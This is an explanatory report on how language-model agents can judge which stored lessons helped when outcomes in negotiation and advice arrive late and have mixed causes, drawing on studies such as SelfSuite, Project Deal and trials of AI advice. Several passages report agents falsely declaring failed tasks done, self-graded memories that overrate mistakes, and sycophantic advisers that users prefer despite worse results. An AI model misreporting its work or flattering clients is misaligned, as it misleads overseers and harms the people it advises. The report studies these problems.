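# Delayed and confounded outcomes: how an agent can tell which stored lesson helped in negotiation and advice

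## Stored lessons and why their results come late

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or running code, and then reads the results. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same from one job to the next, so an agent that is to improve with practice must keep what it learns outside the model. It does this in a memory store, a collection of past cases and lessons. A case is one complete job, such as a negotiation or a request for advice, from the first message to the final result. A lesson is a short piece of guidance that the agent writes after a case and keeps for later ones.

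An agent cannot always tell that a stored lesson is wrong by reading it, so it also needs evidence from later cases in which it acted on the lesson. In software work, the results can arrive within seconds, but in negotiation and advice they may take weeks or years. By then other causes have also affected them, and nobody sees how the same case would have gone without the lesson. Most published methods for judging lessons come from tasks with quick, checkable results, so it is uncertain how well they apply to slower work.

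### How an agent makes and uses a lesson

Memory stores differ in how much they process the record of what an agent did. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes storage, reflection and experience. Storage keeps the trajectory, the step-by-step log of what the agent saw and did, with little change. In reflection, a model reviews a finished trajectory and writes a criticism or a correction. Experience consists of rules extracted by comparing a batch of similar trajectories, and these rules are far shorter than the logs. Lessons can come from reflection or from experience. Either way, they affect a case only after retrieval, which selects a few entries and adds them to the model's input alongside its standing instructions and the latest message.

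*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a system that runs a typical loop. For each new task, the system gathers about twenty candidate lessons, has the model rank them for relevance, and puts the best five in the prompt. The agent attempts the task, and a small set of judges scores the attempt. These judges are further calls to the same model with fixed grading instructions. If the attempt fails, the agent gets one retry with feedback. Finally, the agent writes new lessons, each marked as something to do or something to avoid, and the system updates the track record of every lesson it had retrieved, which is only as reliable as the judges' score.

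### Fast verdicts and slow ones

An agent that repairs a bug can run the project's tests and learn within seconds whether the fix passes. A reliable check like this, which takes little effort to run, is called a verifier. Asgari and colleagues write that without one, an agent has no basis for trying a task again and cannot tell good lessons from bad ones. Their experiments cover both conditions. In AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps, running the code gives direct feedback. In tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under a company policy, agents get no such feedback on whether they obeyed the policy. Removing the judged second attempt lowered performance by 14.9 percentage points on tau2-bench and by only 1.4 to 3.2 points on the two parts of AppWorld. Ordinary commercial and personal affairs don't come with correct answers, whereas even tau2-bench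 has one for every task, which the researchers use to score the agent afterwards.

This report uses two invented agents as running examples. The first negotiates supply contracts for a client, a furniture maker that buys steel brackets. The counterpart, or other side, is the bracket supplier. After an early negotiation, the agent wrote the lesson "Offer a two-year term in exchange for a lower unit price." The two sides sign a contract within days, but the outcome, meaning what finally happens in the client's affairs, takes up to two years to become clear. It includes whether the brackets arrive on time, whether the market price drops below the contract price, and whether the supplier cuts corners to recover the discount.

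The other agent advises on careers, and one of its lessons is "Advise a client who is unhappy at work to ask for a different role before resigning." The client may thank the agent the same evening. Unless somebody tells it, the agent won't learn whether the client asked, whether the employer agreed, or whether the client is better off a year later.

### Delay, mixed causes and the missing comparison

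Credit assignment is working out how much each earlier decision or lesson contributed to a later outcome. The two agents above face difficulties with it that are easy to treat as one problem but need different remedies.

Delay is the simplest problem, because the outcome just hasn't happened yet. Another problem is that outcomes have mixed causes. The price of brackets depends on the steel market, the supplier's order book and every other lesson the agent used that day. A confounder is a particularly awkward extra cause, because it affects both whether the agent uses a lesson and how the case turns out. Suppose the careers agent tends to retrieve its "ask for a different role" lesson for clients who mention a friendly manager. Friendly managers also make good outcomes more likely, whatever the advice, so the lesson will look better than it is.

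The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case without the lesson. If Y₁ is the outcome with the lesson and Y₀ is the outcome without it, the lesson's effect in that case is Y₁ − Y₀, but the agent can observe only one of these outcomes.

The two-year-term lesson shows that each of these can occur alone, given suitable settings:

- Delay alone. The agent negotiates with a simulated supplier, and the simulation needs three weeks to play a contract through. Two copies start from the same state, one with the lesson and one without, and nothing else differs. The agent waits three weeks and then has a clean answer.
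- Mixed causes alone. The simulator is now instant, but the agent retrieves five lessons together. One run with all five ends at a price 4% below a run with none. The agent knows at once what the bundle was worth and still has no idea which lesson earned it. (Trying every subset would take 32 runs.)
- No counterfactual alone. A real supplier receives one message built on this one lesson and agrees within a minute to a 3% cut, which is all the client wanted to know. Perhaps the supplier would have given 3% for a one-year term. The agent cannot go back and ask the same supplier in the same state of mind.

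A real bracket contract has all of these problems at once, and solving one does not solve the others. Waiting two years deals with the delay, but it does not separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the steel market. A complete record of the steel market would help separate them, but it would not show how a different negotiation would have turned out.

### The helps-and-hurts ledger

The usual way of scoring lessons mostly fails to account for delayed or confounded outcomes. In SelfSuite, every lesson has counters for uses, helps and hurts. After each task, every lesson retrieved for it gains a help if the task succeeded or a hurt if it failed. The system gives lessons with persistently bad records less weight in later retrieval and may remove them.

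Other researchers keep similar records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a baseline that scores a lesson by its share of successful uses multiplied by log(1 + n), where n is the number of uses. Every second round it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth, sparing lessons with fewer than three uses. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule to stored cases. Once the agent has retrieved a case more than a set number of times, the system deletes it if the average result of those uses is at or below a threshold.

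All these scores estimate the average outcome when the agent retrieves a lesson, whereas the quantity of interest is the average of Y₁ − Y₀. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), which scores its memory entries by mean later reward, states that this score is not causal attribution and that when the agent retrieves several entries together, the shared result does not identify what each contributed.

The ledger is a fair guide only if the verdict is available and correct when the system makes the entry. SelfSuite never sees the true answers during deployment, so its own judges supply the verdict. Before any calibration, those judges were very strict. They passed 6% of tau2-bench's airline tasks, although the agent had succeeded on 66%. They therefore counted at least nine in ten real successes as failures, and a ledger filled from their verdicts would debit the lessons behind those successes.

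Errors in the other direction may be worse. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias of a stored score as b = r − U, the grade a model gave minus the true usefulness. Among wrong episodes, b was positive on average, and the most overrated mistakes tended to have the most influence on later decisions. This can happen even when the score plays no part in retrieval, because the agent sees the high grade attached to an episode and trusts that episode more. The damage was moderate in the paper's main test, a benchmark of database queries. The agent reached 52.4% with no memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% once the researchers had corrected the inflated grades.

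A lesson also deserves credit for an outcome only if the agent used it. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded runs on software repair tasks. They used a model to compare each delivered memory entry with what the agent could already see, and then to track the agent's later actions. Most entries were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, between 51% and 80% went unused, depending on the memory system. Scoring every retrieved entry by the outcome of the run would have credited or blamed the irrelevant and unused entries too.

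Even a lesson that changes the result may do so for reasons unrelated to its content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ReasoningBank, a memory system that supplies only condensed lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made hardly any difference.

Even when the agent follows a lesson, something else may cause the result. In the runs that Xu and colleagues examined, 23.2% of those with helpful memory use failed anyway, and 5 of the 16 with harmful use succeeded. The second sample is small, and both figures come from a judge's reading of logs rather than from experiments. Still, the ledger entry would have been wrong in each of these runs. Wang and colleagues add that task difficulty can be a confounder, since retrieval may select certain lessons mainly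 for difficult tasks and so make them look harmful.

Even crude averages of a lesson's past results can still be worth keeping if those results are judged correctly. Xiong and colleagues tested their deletion rule with a strict evaluator, simulated by comparing results with the correct answers, and with a coarse one that relied on a language model's judgment. On a network-intrusion task, the rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict evaluator but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the coarse one.

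The agents in the two running examples lack true verdicts on their lessons. The bracket negotiator can leave its ledger blank for two years, or it can record a lesson as helpful on the day the deal is signed. If it records on that day, the ledger will show which lessons precede signatures, and a lesson that tells the agent to concede quickly would score very well. In negotiation, the ledger can therefore rank a harmful lesson above a useful one. The careers agent can likewise record nothing or count thank-you messages.

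### What a wrong lesson does

Bad lessons matter because agents often follow their memories closely. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, one each for querying health records, driving and detecting network attacks. They found that when the present task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output also closely resembles the stored output, which they call experience-following. Both good and bad records spread this way. The health-records agent scored 16.9% with a fixed memory of 100 correct cases. It scored 13.0% when it stored every case it handled, right or wrong, and 38.9% when it stored only the cases it got right.

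Those experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, but newer models copy as well. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a software tool, changed one detail of the tool without telling them, such as whether priority 1 means highest or lowest, and then set a similar task. The documentation did not explain what the values meant. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, agents whose experience was still valid in 100%, and agents with out-of-date experience in 23%. Agents with out-of-date experience reported the task as done in 92% of their failed runs. A ledger that relied on such reports would have recorded the out-of-date memory as helpful in runs where it caused the failure.

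These findings concern raw records of past cases, and condensed lessons seem to influence agents less. Across four memory systems, Zhao and colleagues found that agents depended heavily on raw trajectories and often disregarded condensed guidance. But the content of short guidance can matter. Wang and colleagues gave one model the same 30 AppWorld tasks with no written skills, with useful ones and with deliberately wrong ones, and it succeeded on 23%, 40% and 20% respectively. The useful skills clearly helped, but the drop with the wrong ones was only about one task in thirty, which is too small to support a conclusion.

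The larger worry is what happens afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle that they call error reproduction. A faulty lesson leads the agent into a faulty action; the log of that case goes into the store; and when the agent later distils new lessons from its logs, it may write the same fault down again in fresh words. Deleting the original lesson then changes nothing in the logs or in the lessons that descend from it. (Repeatedly rewriting the stored lessons can do damage of its own.)

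It is uncertain how often this happens. The researchers flagged a lesson as suspect if the success rate was at least five points lower in runs that retrieved it than in runs that did not. In most of the six settings, suspect lessons had suspect parents more often than other lessons did, and the largest gap in rates was 0.55. But this is an association, reported without group sizes or a usable margin of error, and harder tasks could also produce it. A firmer result is that agents that discarded newly written guidance after one use did better than agents that stored it in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points. This fits error reproduction, but simple reuse of poor guidance would explain it equally well.

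*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of a single lesson in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. One task asked which of the code repositories a user had contributed to had more than 100 stars, the site's marks of approval. None did, so the correct answer was "N/A". An early version of the system let the lesson-writing step see that answer, and it produced a lesson advising the agent to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The advice is correct as stated, but the agent retrieved it on three related tasks and answered "N/A" on those too, although each had repositories to name. The agent failed all eight attempts at each of these tasks.

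A later version of the system wrote a different lesson, which was to open the agent's list of projects, sort it by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded at the same three tasks in all eight attempts. Song and colleagues caution that they had made two changes at once, so they cannot tell from the comparison which one mattered. They had hidden the correct answer from the lesson writer, and they had excluded lucky successes, where the agent was right for the wrong reasons, from the lesson writer's source material. A model judge flagged 412 such successes among the 7,937 attempts that the benchmark accepted as correct. In 192 of those, "N/A" was part of the correct answer and the agent had given no final answer.

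WebArena reported each of the 24 failures as soon as the attempt ended, so the lesson's score in a ledger would have started to fall after the first one. But if the bracket negotiator's lesson about two-year terms were equally bad, and it closed one contract every two weeks, it would sign about fifty contracts based on that lesson before the first one expired.

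## What a negotiated deal reveals about the tactic used

On the day a deal closes, the bracket negotiator has the price, the delivery terms and a transcript of every message. This is far more than the careers agent ever gets, but it isn't enough to judge the lesson. The record doesn't show what terms the counterpart would have accepted if pressed, how it would have answered offers the agent never made, or how the contract will perform.

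### One price, two verdicts

Suppose the furniture maker also wants to sell a used panel saw, and the agent sells it for 9,200 while following the lesson "Make one counter-offer, then accept." The client's reservation value, the lowest price it would accept, is 8,000, so the client gains 1,200. Whether that is a good result depends on the buyer's reservation value, the highest price the buyer would pay, which buyers normally hide. The seller's share of the available gain is (p − s)/(b − s), where p is the price and s and b are the seller's and buyer's reservation values. If the buyer would have paid at most 9,300, the agent missed only 100, and the sale is excellent because the seller got 92% of the gain. If the buyer would have paid up to 11,000, the agent missed 1,800, and the sale is poor because the seller got only 40%. The transcript could be identical in both cases.

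The sale does show that the buyer, if sensible, had a limit of at least 9,200. Refusals are less informative, because a buyer who turned down 9,800 along the way may have been unable to pay it or may have hoped for a better offer. The agent also doesn't learn what one more counter-offer, say at 9,600, would have done. A buyer with a limit of 9,300 would have refused it and might have walked away, whereas a buyer with a limit of 11,000 could have paid the extra 400. The helps-and-hurts ledger would record a help in both cases, even though the lesson was right for one buyer and wrong for the other.

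A weak AI agent's acceptance of a deal is poor evidence that the terms suit its client. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The prompts included the payoff formulas, so the models could check a contract for losses. The least capable models still accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the most capable. Overall, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. When almost every negotiation ends in agreement, counting agreements does little to separate good lessons from bad ones.

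The sale of the saw is mostly over once the buyer collects it, but the bracket contract has barely begun when the parties sign it. If deliveries later go wrong, the agent's tactic may or may not be the cause.

### Learning from one deal after another

People who negotiate repeatedly have the same gaps in their information, yet they become good at reaching agreement. Davis and Hyndman (2021), whose experiments Liang and Xu review, found high agreement rates and little delay among human bargainers even when one side held private information. They attributed this to experience, institutional norms and communication. But while negotiators always learn whether they reached agreement, they can't work out from the price alone how much better a deal they could have got, so experience may not teach them that. Information from the other side can help. Camerer and colleagues (2019), also covered in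 the review, found that the text of free-form bargaining contains signals that predict the outcome.

An agent that learns the buyers' limits after its sales can work out whether a different fixed price would have earned more. Suppose it sells three identical saws at 9,200 each, and the buyers' limits are 9,300, 10,500 and 11,000. From the prices alone, the agent knows only that it made all three sales and gained a total of 3,600 over the client's minimum of 8,000 per saw. If the buyers then reveal their limits, the agent can calculate that a firm price of 10,400 would have lost the first sale but made the other two, for a total gain of 4,800. The limits are enough to test a rule as simple as a fixed price because a sensible buyer accepts any price up to the limit.

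Most lessons can't be judged from the buyer's limit alone. A lesson about tone, or about which topic to raise first, may affect whether a buyer with a given limit agrees at all. The limit a buyer reports may also be unreliable, since a buyer who expects to come back next year has a good reason to understate it.

Language models often fail to improve when they have only the transcripts of earlier negotiations. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play a buyer and a seller for 20 rounds, with the buyer's budget and the seller's cost both private. Although the models could read the earlier negotiations, in most pairings the results in the last five rounds were about the same as in the first five. Results improved when the researchers added a second model that imitated the opponent based on its past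 messages, so that the agent could test several replies and choose the one that did best. This method requires an opponent that the agent meets repeatedly. The second model is also instructed to favour reactions that help the agent when it is unsure how the opponent would react. This encourages the agent to try new approaches, but it would be a bad basis for judging afterwards whether a tactic had worked.

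Liu and colleagues also compared seven styles of instruction, among them "cunning", "desperate", "fairness valuing" and tit-for-tat, and no style was best against every other. They prove more generally that, in their games, any fixed way of negotiating has some opponent against whom it earns at most 1/M of the best possible result, where M is the number of different messages the agent could send. Such an opponent could be a buyer who concedes only on hearing one exact sentence. Real buyers are not like that, but "be firm" may still have a different value against each kind of counterpart, rather than a single value for the ledger to estimate. Its score would then depend on which kinds the agent happened to meet.

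### A useless lesson with a good record

Enough cases would average all this out if the agent used each lesson in a fair mixture of them, but retrieval doesn't work that way.

Suppose the agent now sells finished furniture for the same client, and one of its lessons is "Mention early that other buyers are interested." Suppose also that this lesson never changes a buyer's decision. A case is a success if the agent sells at or above the client's target price, which happens in 70% of cases in a strong market and 40% in a weak one, whatever the agent does. When the market is strong, the client's instructions tend to mention other enquiries, and the retrieval step picks lessons that resemble the instructions. So the agent retrieves this lesson in 80 of 100 strong-market cases but only 20 of 100 weak-market cases.

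| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Strong market | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Weak market | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All cases | 64 of 100 (64%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

The ledger contains only the bottom row, where the lesson appears to add 18 percentage points, but all of that difference comes from the market. Strong markets make up 80% of the cases with the lesson and 20% of those without it, and a strong market adds 30 points (70% versus 40%), so the gap is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.18.

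An ordinary significance test on the bottom row gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The gap indeed isn't due to chance, so ten times as many cases would leave it at 18 points and make the p-value far smaller. Even if using the lesson lowered the success rate by 10 points in both kinds of market, the ledger would still show 54% success with it and 46% without.

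The apparent benefit disappears when the agent compares only cases from the same state of the market, as the upper rows of the table do. But this requires an accurate record of that state. Suppose the record is wrong in one case out of five, whether or not the agent used the lesson. Among the cases the agent labels strong, the success rate is then 68% with the lesson and 55% without it. Among those it labels weak, the rates are 55% and 42%. Comparing cases with the same label therefore removes only about 5 of the 18 percentage points of false benefit.

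Real negotiations have many possible confounders besides the market. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience that the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation the design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. When top models from different companies faced each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. An agent that can't tell how urgently the other side needs a deal, or which model is negotiating for it, can't sort its records by either factor.

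### What settlement adds

Some of what the parties cannot see when they sign a contract becomes clear only when they carry it out. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a simulation built around that delay. Six invented countries, each controlled by an AI agent, trade goods for five simulated years but can bargain only in the first quarter of each year. Once both sides sign a proposal, the software converts it into tariffs and trade shares, and it rejects terms that the trade network cannot support.

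The simulation settles contracts at the end of every quarter. It calculates each request by multiplying the importer's demand by the share agreed with the exporter. If the requests exceed what the exporter can produce, the simulation rations the supply. For example, if an exporter can produce 100 units of cobalt and two partners with equal priority request 90 and 60, they receive 60 and 40, although both contracts were valid. Deliveries then feed into a simple model of each economy, and the final score combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards import and export targets. Kong and colleagues point out that by then the effects of several transactions may have mixed together.

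PromptLLM, an agent told to reason step by step but given no memory of earlier negotiations, reached agreement 75% of the time and had an average final score of 57.1 out of 100. TACTIC, which Kong and colleagues designed to learn from settlement, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. The agreement rate ranked all five agents they tested in the same order as the final score, so it was a usable early sign of which agent was better. It was much less useful for telling how much better, since TACTIC led the next agent by only 5 points on agreement but by 8.6 points on the final score. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Kong and colleagues draw, which is that the agreement rate is a poor proxy for the value of deals after execution. Even though the agreement rate ranked the agents correctly, it may still fail to rank the lessons within one agent.

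TACTIC's memory resembles the ledger but uses a better measure of success. Each record holds the counterpart, the proposed terms, whether the parties signed, and what was delivered at settlement. A fixed rule scores the record on whether the terms took effect, how far they closed a gap in the country's targets, and what happened to its economy. For a new negotiation, the system finds records with a relevant partner and product and ranks them by score. A language model also compares the plan with the deliveries for each settled agreement and writes a short lesson for next time.

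To see whether this helps, the researchers ran 20 consecutive episodes, each covering the full five years, and repeated the series three times. TACTIC's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three. A version with the same parts, but with its memory reset after every episode, rose from 58.4 to 65.2. Stored lessons cannot explain that gain of almost 7 points. Perhaps the later episodes were easier, since every agent met them in the same order. TACTIC's memory would appear to add 15 points if we compared only its own early and late scores, but it finished 8 points above the reset version.

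Those 8 points come from the records, opponent profiles and written guidance together, and one logged case shows how hard it would be to divide them up. TACTIC, playing a manufacturing country, sought a larger share of a partner's vehicle imports, but the unmet part of its export target only fell from 0.18 to 0.17. In a later episode it asked for a modest share of the partner's machinery imports together with a small tariff cut. The unmet part of the machinery target fell from 0.22 to 0.09, and the country's score rose from 58 to 62. The agent had changed both the product and the structure of the offer, so the natural lesson to record, "switch from vehicles to machinery," may be wrong. Perhaps a small request with a tariff cut would have worked for vehicles too.

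Kong and colleagues could restart the simulation from the same conditions and swap the countries that each agent controlled, but nobody can rerun a negotiation with the bracket supplier in this way. TradeWar gives the average result of a way of negotiating over many runs, under rules that its designers wrote. Nobody has a record of the supplier's reservation value, and its deliveries may slip for a reason that no simulation included. Even if an accurate simulation showed that a tactic works on average, the tactic could still put off this supplier. The researchers say that TradeWar doesn't model real diplomacy, and that designing the agent and its test together may have favoured the agent.

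### Running the same market more than once

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real negotiation while keeping the comparison. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Claude agents then bargained for them with no human involvement. Each person had a budget of $100, and the goods were real belongings. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel and afterwards honoured the 186 deals from one of them, worth just over $4,000. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

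In one of four parallel markets, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, an Opus agent acting for the same seller sold it to the same buyer for $65. From the $38 sale alone, the seller could not have known that the buyer might pay so much more. One pair of sales could be luck, because the agents don't behave identically from run to run, but Opus also got better prices on average. Across the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more. In a separate estimate covering all four markets, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less for the same item. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12.

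The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals at 4.05 and the Haiku deals at 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets, without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, and it doesn't prove that nobody could tell. Still, an agent that judged its negotiating by its client's satisfaction would have learned very little here.

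However, a stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found, as Project Deal did, that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones, based on more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. But Liang and Xu found that this advantage did not hold reliably between models from different companies. Alibaba's highly capable best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models. The bracket negotiator should therefore be wary of crediting a lesson with an improvement that began when it, or its supplier, changed models.

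Project Deal also contains a real case of confounding. Some participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, and the items their agents sold went for about $6 more. An agent keeping a ledger would have credited the aggression. But those participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either.

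Anthropic concludes that bargaining instructions mattered much less than the model. The evidence about instructions is weaker, because people chose their own bargaining style, whereas Haiku was assigned at random in the mixed markets. The estimates are also imprecise. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 18. The experiment could therefore have missed a lesson worth 10 points, which would be well worth keeping.

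Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, found that telling agents to be ruthless had a small effect. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, gives the figures. There were 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by six times as much. This finding is compatible with Project Deal, which was too small to detect so slight an advantage.

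By contrast, MIT Sloan, the business school, reports that warmth helped agents reach deals in a negotiation competition where people from around the world wrote and refined the agents' instructions. According to Realtid, warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. These agents negotiated over chairs, rental contracts and job offers rather than books. People who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects, which would make warmth look more useful than it is, much as aggression did before Anthropic allowed for the asking prices.

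Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew their clients. Each participant ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. An agent that scored its trades by what it believed its client liked would have preferred the wrong book in about two pairs out of five.

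## What a person's later report reveals about the advice

A negotiating agent makes the deal itself, but the careers agent can only suggest a step. Its client decides whether to take that step, does it well or badly, and is usually the only person who can say months later how things went. By the time the client writes "I took your advice and things are better," a good deal has happened that the agent never saw.

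### The steps between a lesson and a report

The agent itself takes the first step, and it may retrieve the lesson about asking for a different role and then ignore it, as Zhao and colleagues found that agents often do with condensed guidance. It may also weaken the lesson as the conversation goes on. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Asked the same question directly, ChatGPT-5.5 gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested an amount in about 64% of chats, and its average suggestion was £36.70. The researchers attribute the difference to the model accommodating the person it was talking to. If an agent had stored the lesson "Recommend giving everything," conversations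 like these would not have tested it.

Next, the client chooses among suggestions and tries one. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and published its exchange with one milk seller who wanted something else to sell. The adviser offered five ideas, and the seller picked other dairy products. The adviser then recommended asking customers what they wanted, finding a reliable supplier and starting with a small quantity. The seller later wrote that no reliable supplier had turned up and that customers didn't love the new products, and later still that yoghurt hadn't worked. Perhaps nobody nearby wanted yoghurt, the yoghurt was poor, or the seller had skipped the small trial. The price of milk had also gone up recently and driven some customers away, which would have hurt profits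 whatever the adviser said.

These steps dilute the evidence even when nothing biases it. Suppose the careers agent uses a retrieved lesson in 80% of cases, half of those clients decide to follow it, and 60% of those who do carry it out properly. Then only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of the cases test the lesson. If the lesson raises the success rate by 20 percentage points when a client carries it out properly, and does nothing otherwise, the average gain over all the cases is 4.8 points. The number of cases needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the agent would need about 17 times as many cases as it would if every case tested the lesson.

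Looking only at the clients who followed the advice may not solve this problem, because they chose to follow it and may differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome.

### "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

The most direct test of such reports is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that part of their life, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time.

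The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. In eight, the model discussed the chosen problem. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth, the control, the model talked about the participant's hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

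Of the people who had discussed a problem with the model, 75.6% later said that they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% said that they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the rate among people who had discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers had assigned that setting at random, so they could attribute the increase to it. The other two settings made no detectable difference.

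The follow-up survey also included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was nearly the same among those who had discussed a personal problem (1.00) and those who had talked about hobbies (0.98), so an agent should not treat the higher ratings as strong support for its lessons.

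Changes in well-being followed the same pattern. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics including mood, sleep and anxiety, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but there was no detectable difference at the follow-up. People who followed the advice had improved more than those who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger.

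If the careers agent had held these conversations and credited its lessons whenever a client followed the advice and said it helped, it would have wrongly confirmed those lessons. In the reports, followers would have been a full point ahead, and the agent would have attributed this gap to its careers guidance, even though the gap also appears after a chat about hobbies.

Luettgau and colleagues caution that they couldn't assign people to follow advice, so people who were already ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better. They add that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it. Nobody observed whether participants followed the advice, and people misremember what they did or describe it flatteringly. The researchers also don't rule out that acting on any suggestion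 from an AI, even about a hobby, does people some good.

The trial doesn't show that personal advice is useless. It had no group that went without a conversation, and two or three weeks is too short to see the results of most career decisions. A general well-being score may also hardly change when someone solves a single problem. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o did, but a comparison between people who follow the advice and people who don't would still be confounded.

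Outside a trial, without a hobby group for comparison, it is harder to tell whether advice helped. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares users and non-users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, among people with chronic conditions. Of the active users, 36.9% reported that their physical health had improved, compared with 23.3% of non-users. But 91.7% of users took their medication reliably, compared with 76.4% of non-users. Ash may have encouraged them to take it, or people who look after themselves may be more likely to keep using a health app.

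### Advice that clients like

An agent can ask for a rating at the end of the conversation instead of waiting weeks for a later report, but clients tend to rate an adviser higher for agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that supported their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the supportive AI found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one, and intended more strongly to act on the advice. Despite these higher ratings, they were less satisfied with their real social contacts over the three weeks, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference was small and the measure was exploratory.

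In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people rated a supportive AI higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. Stanford University (2026) describes a related study in the journal *Science*, in which agreeable AI left users less empathetic and more certain that they were right, even though they preferred it. A ledger that relied on same-day ratings would therefore favour a lesson such as "Begin by telling the client that the plan is sound."

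Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment compared an AI adviser with a human one and with no adviser. Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advice for both quality and persuasiveness. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds, and advice may have led some people to give more and others less, which would not show in the averages.

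The experiment also suggests how a client can truthfully report following advice that changed nothing. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and the amount participants planned to give beforehand strongly predicted the amount they gave. If a client has already decided to ask for a different role and the careers agent approves, the client will ask for it and report following the advice. The agent can detect some of these cases by asking for the client's plan before giving advice, as Maier and colleagues did.

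### Helping some clients and harming others

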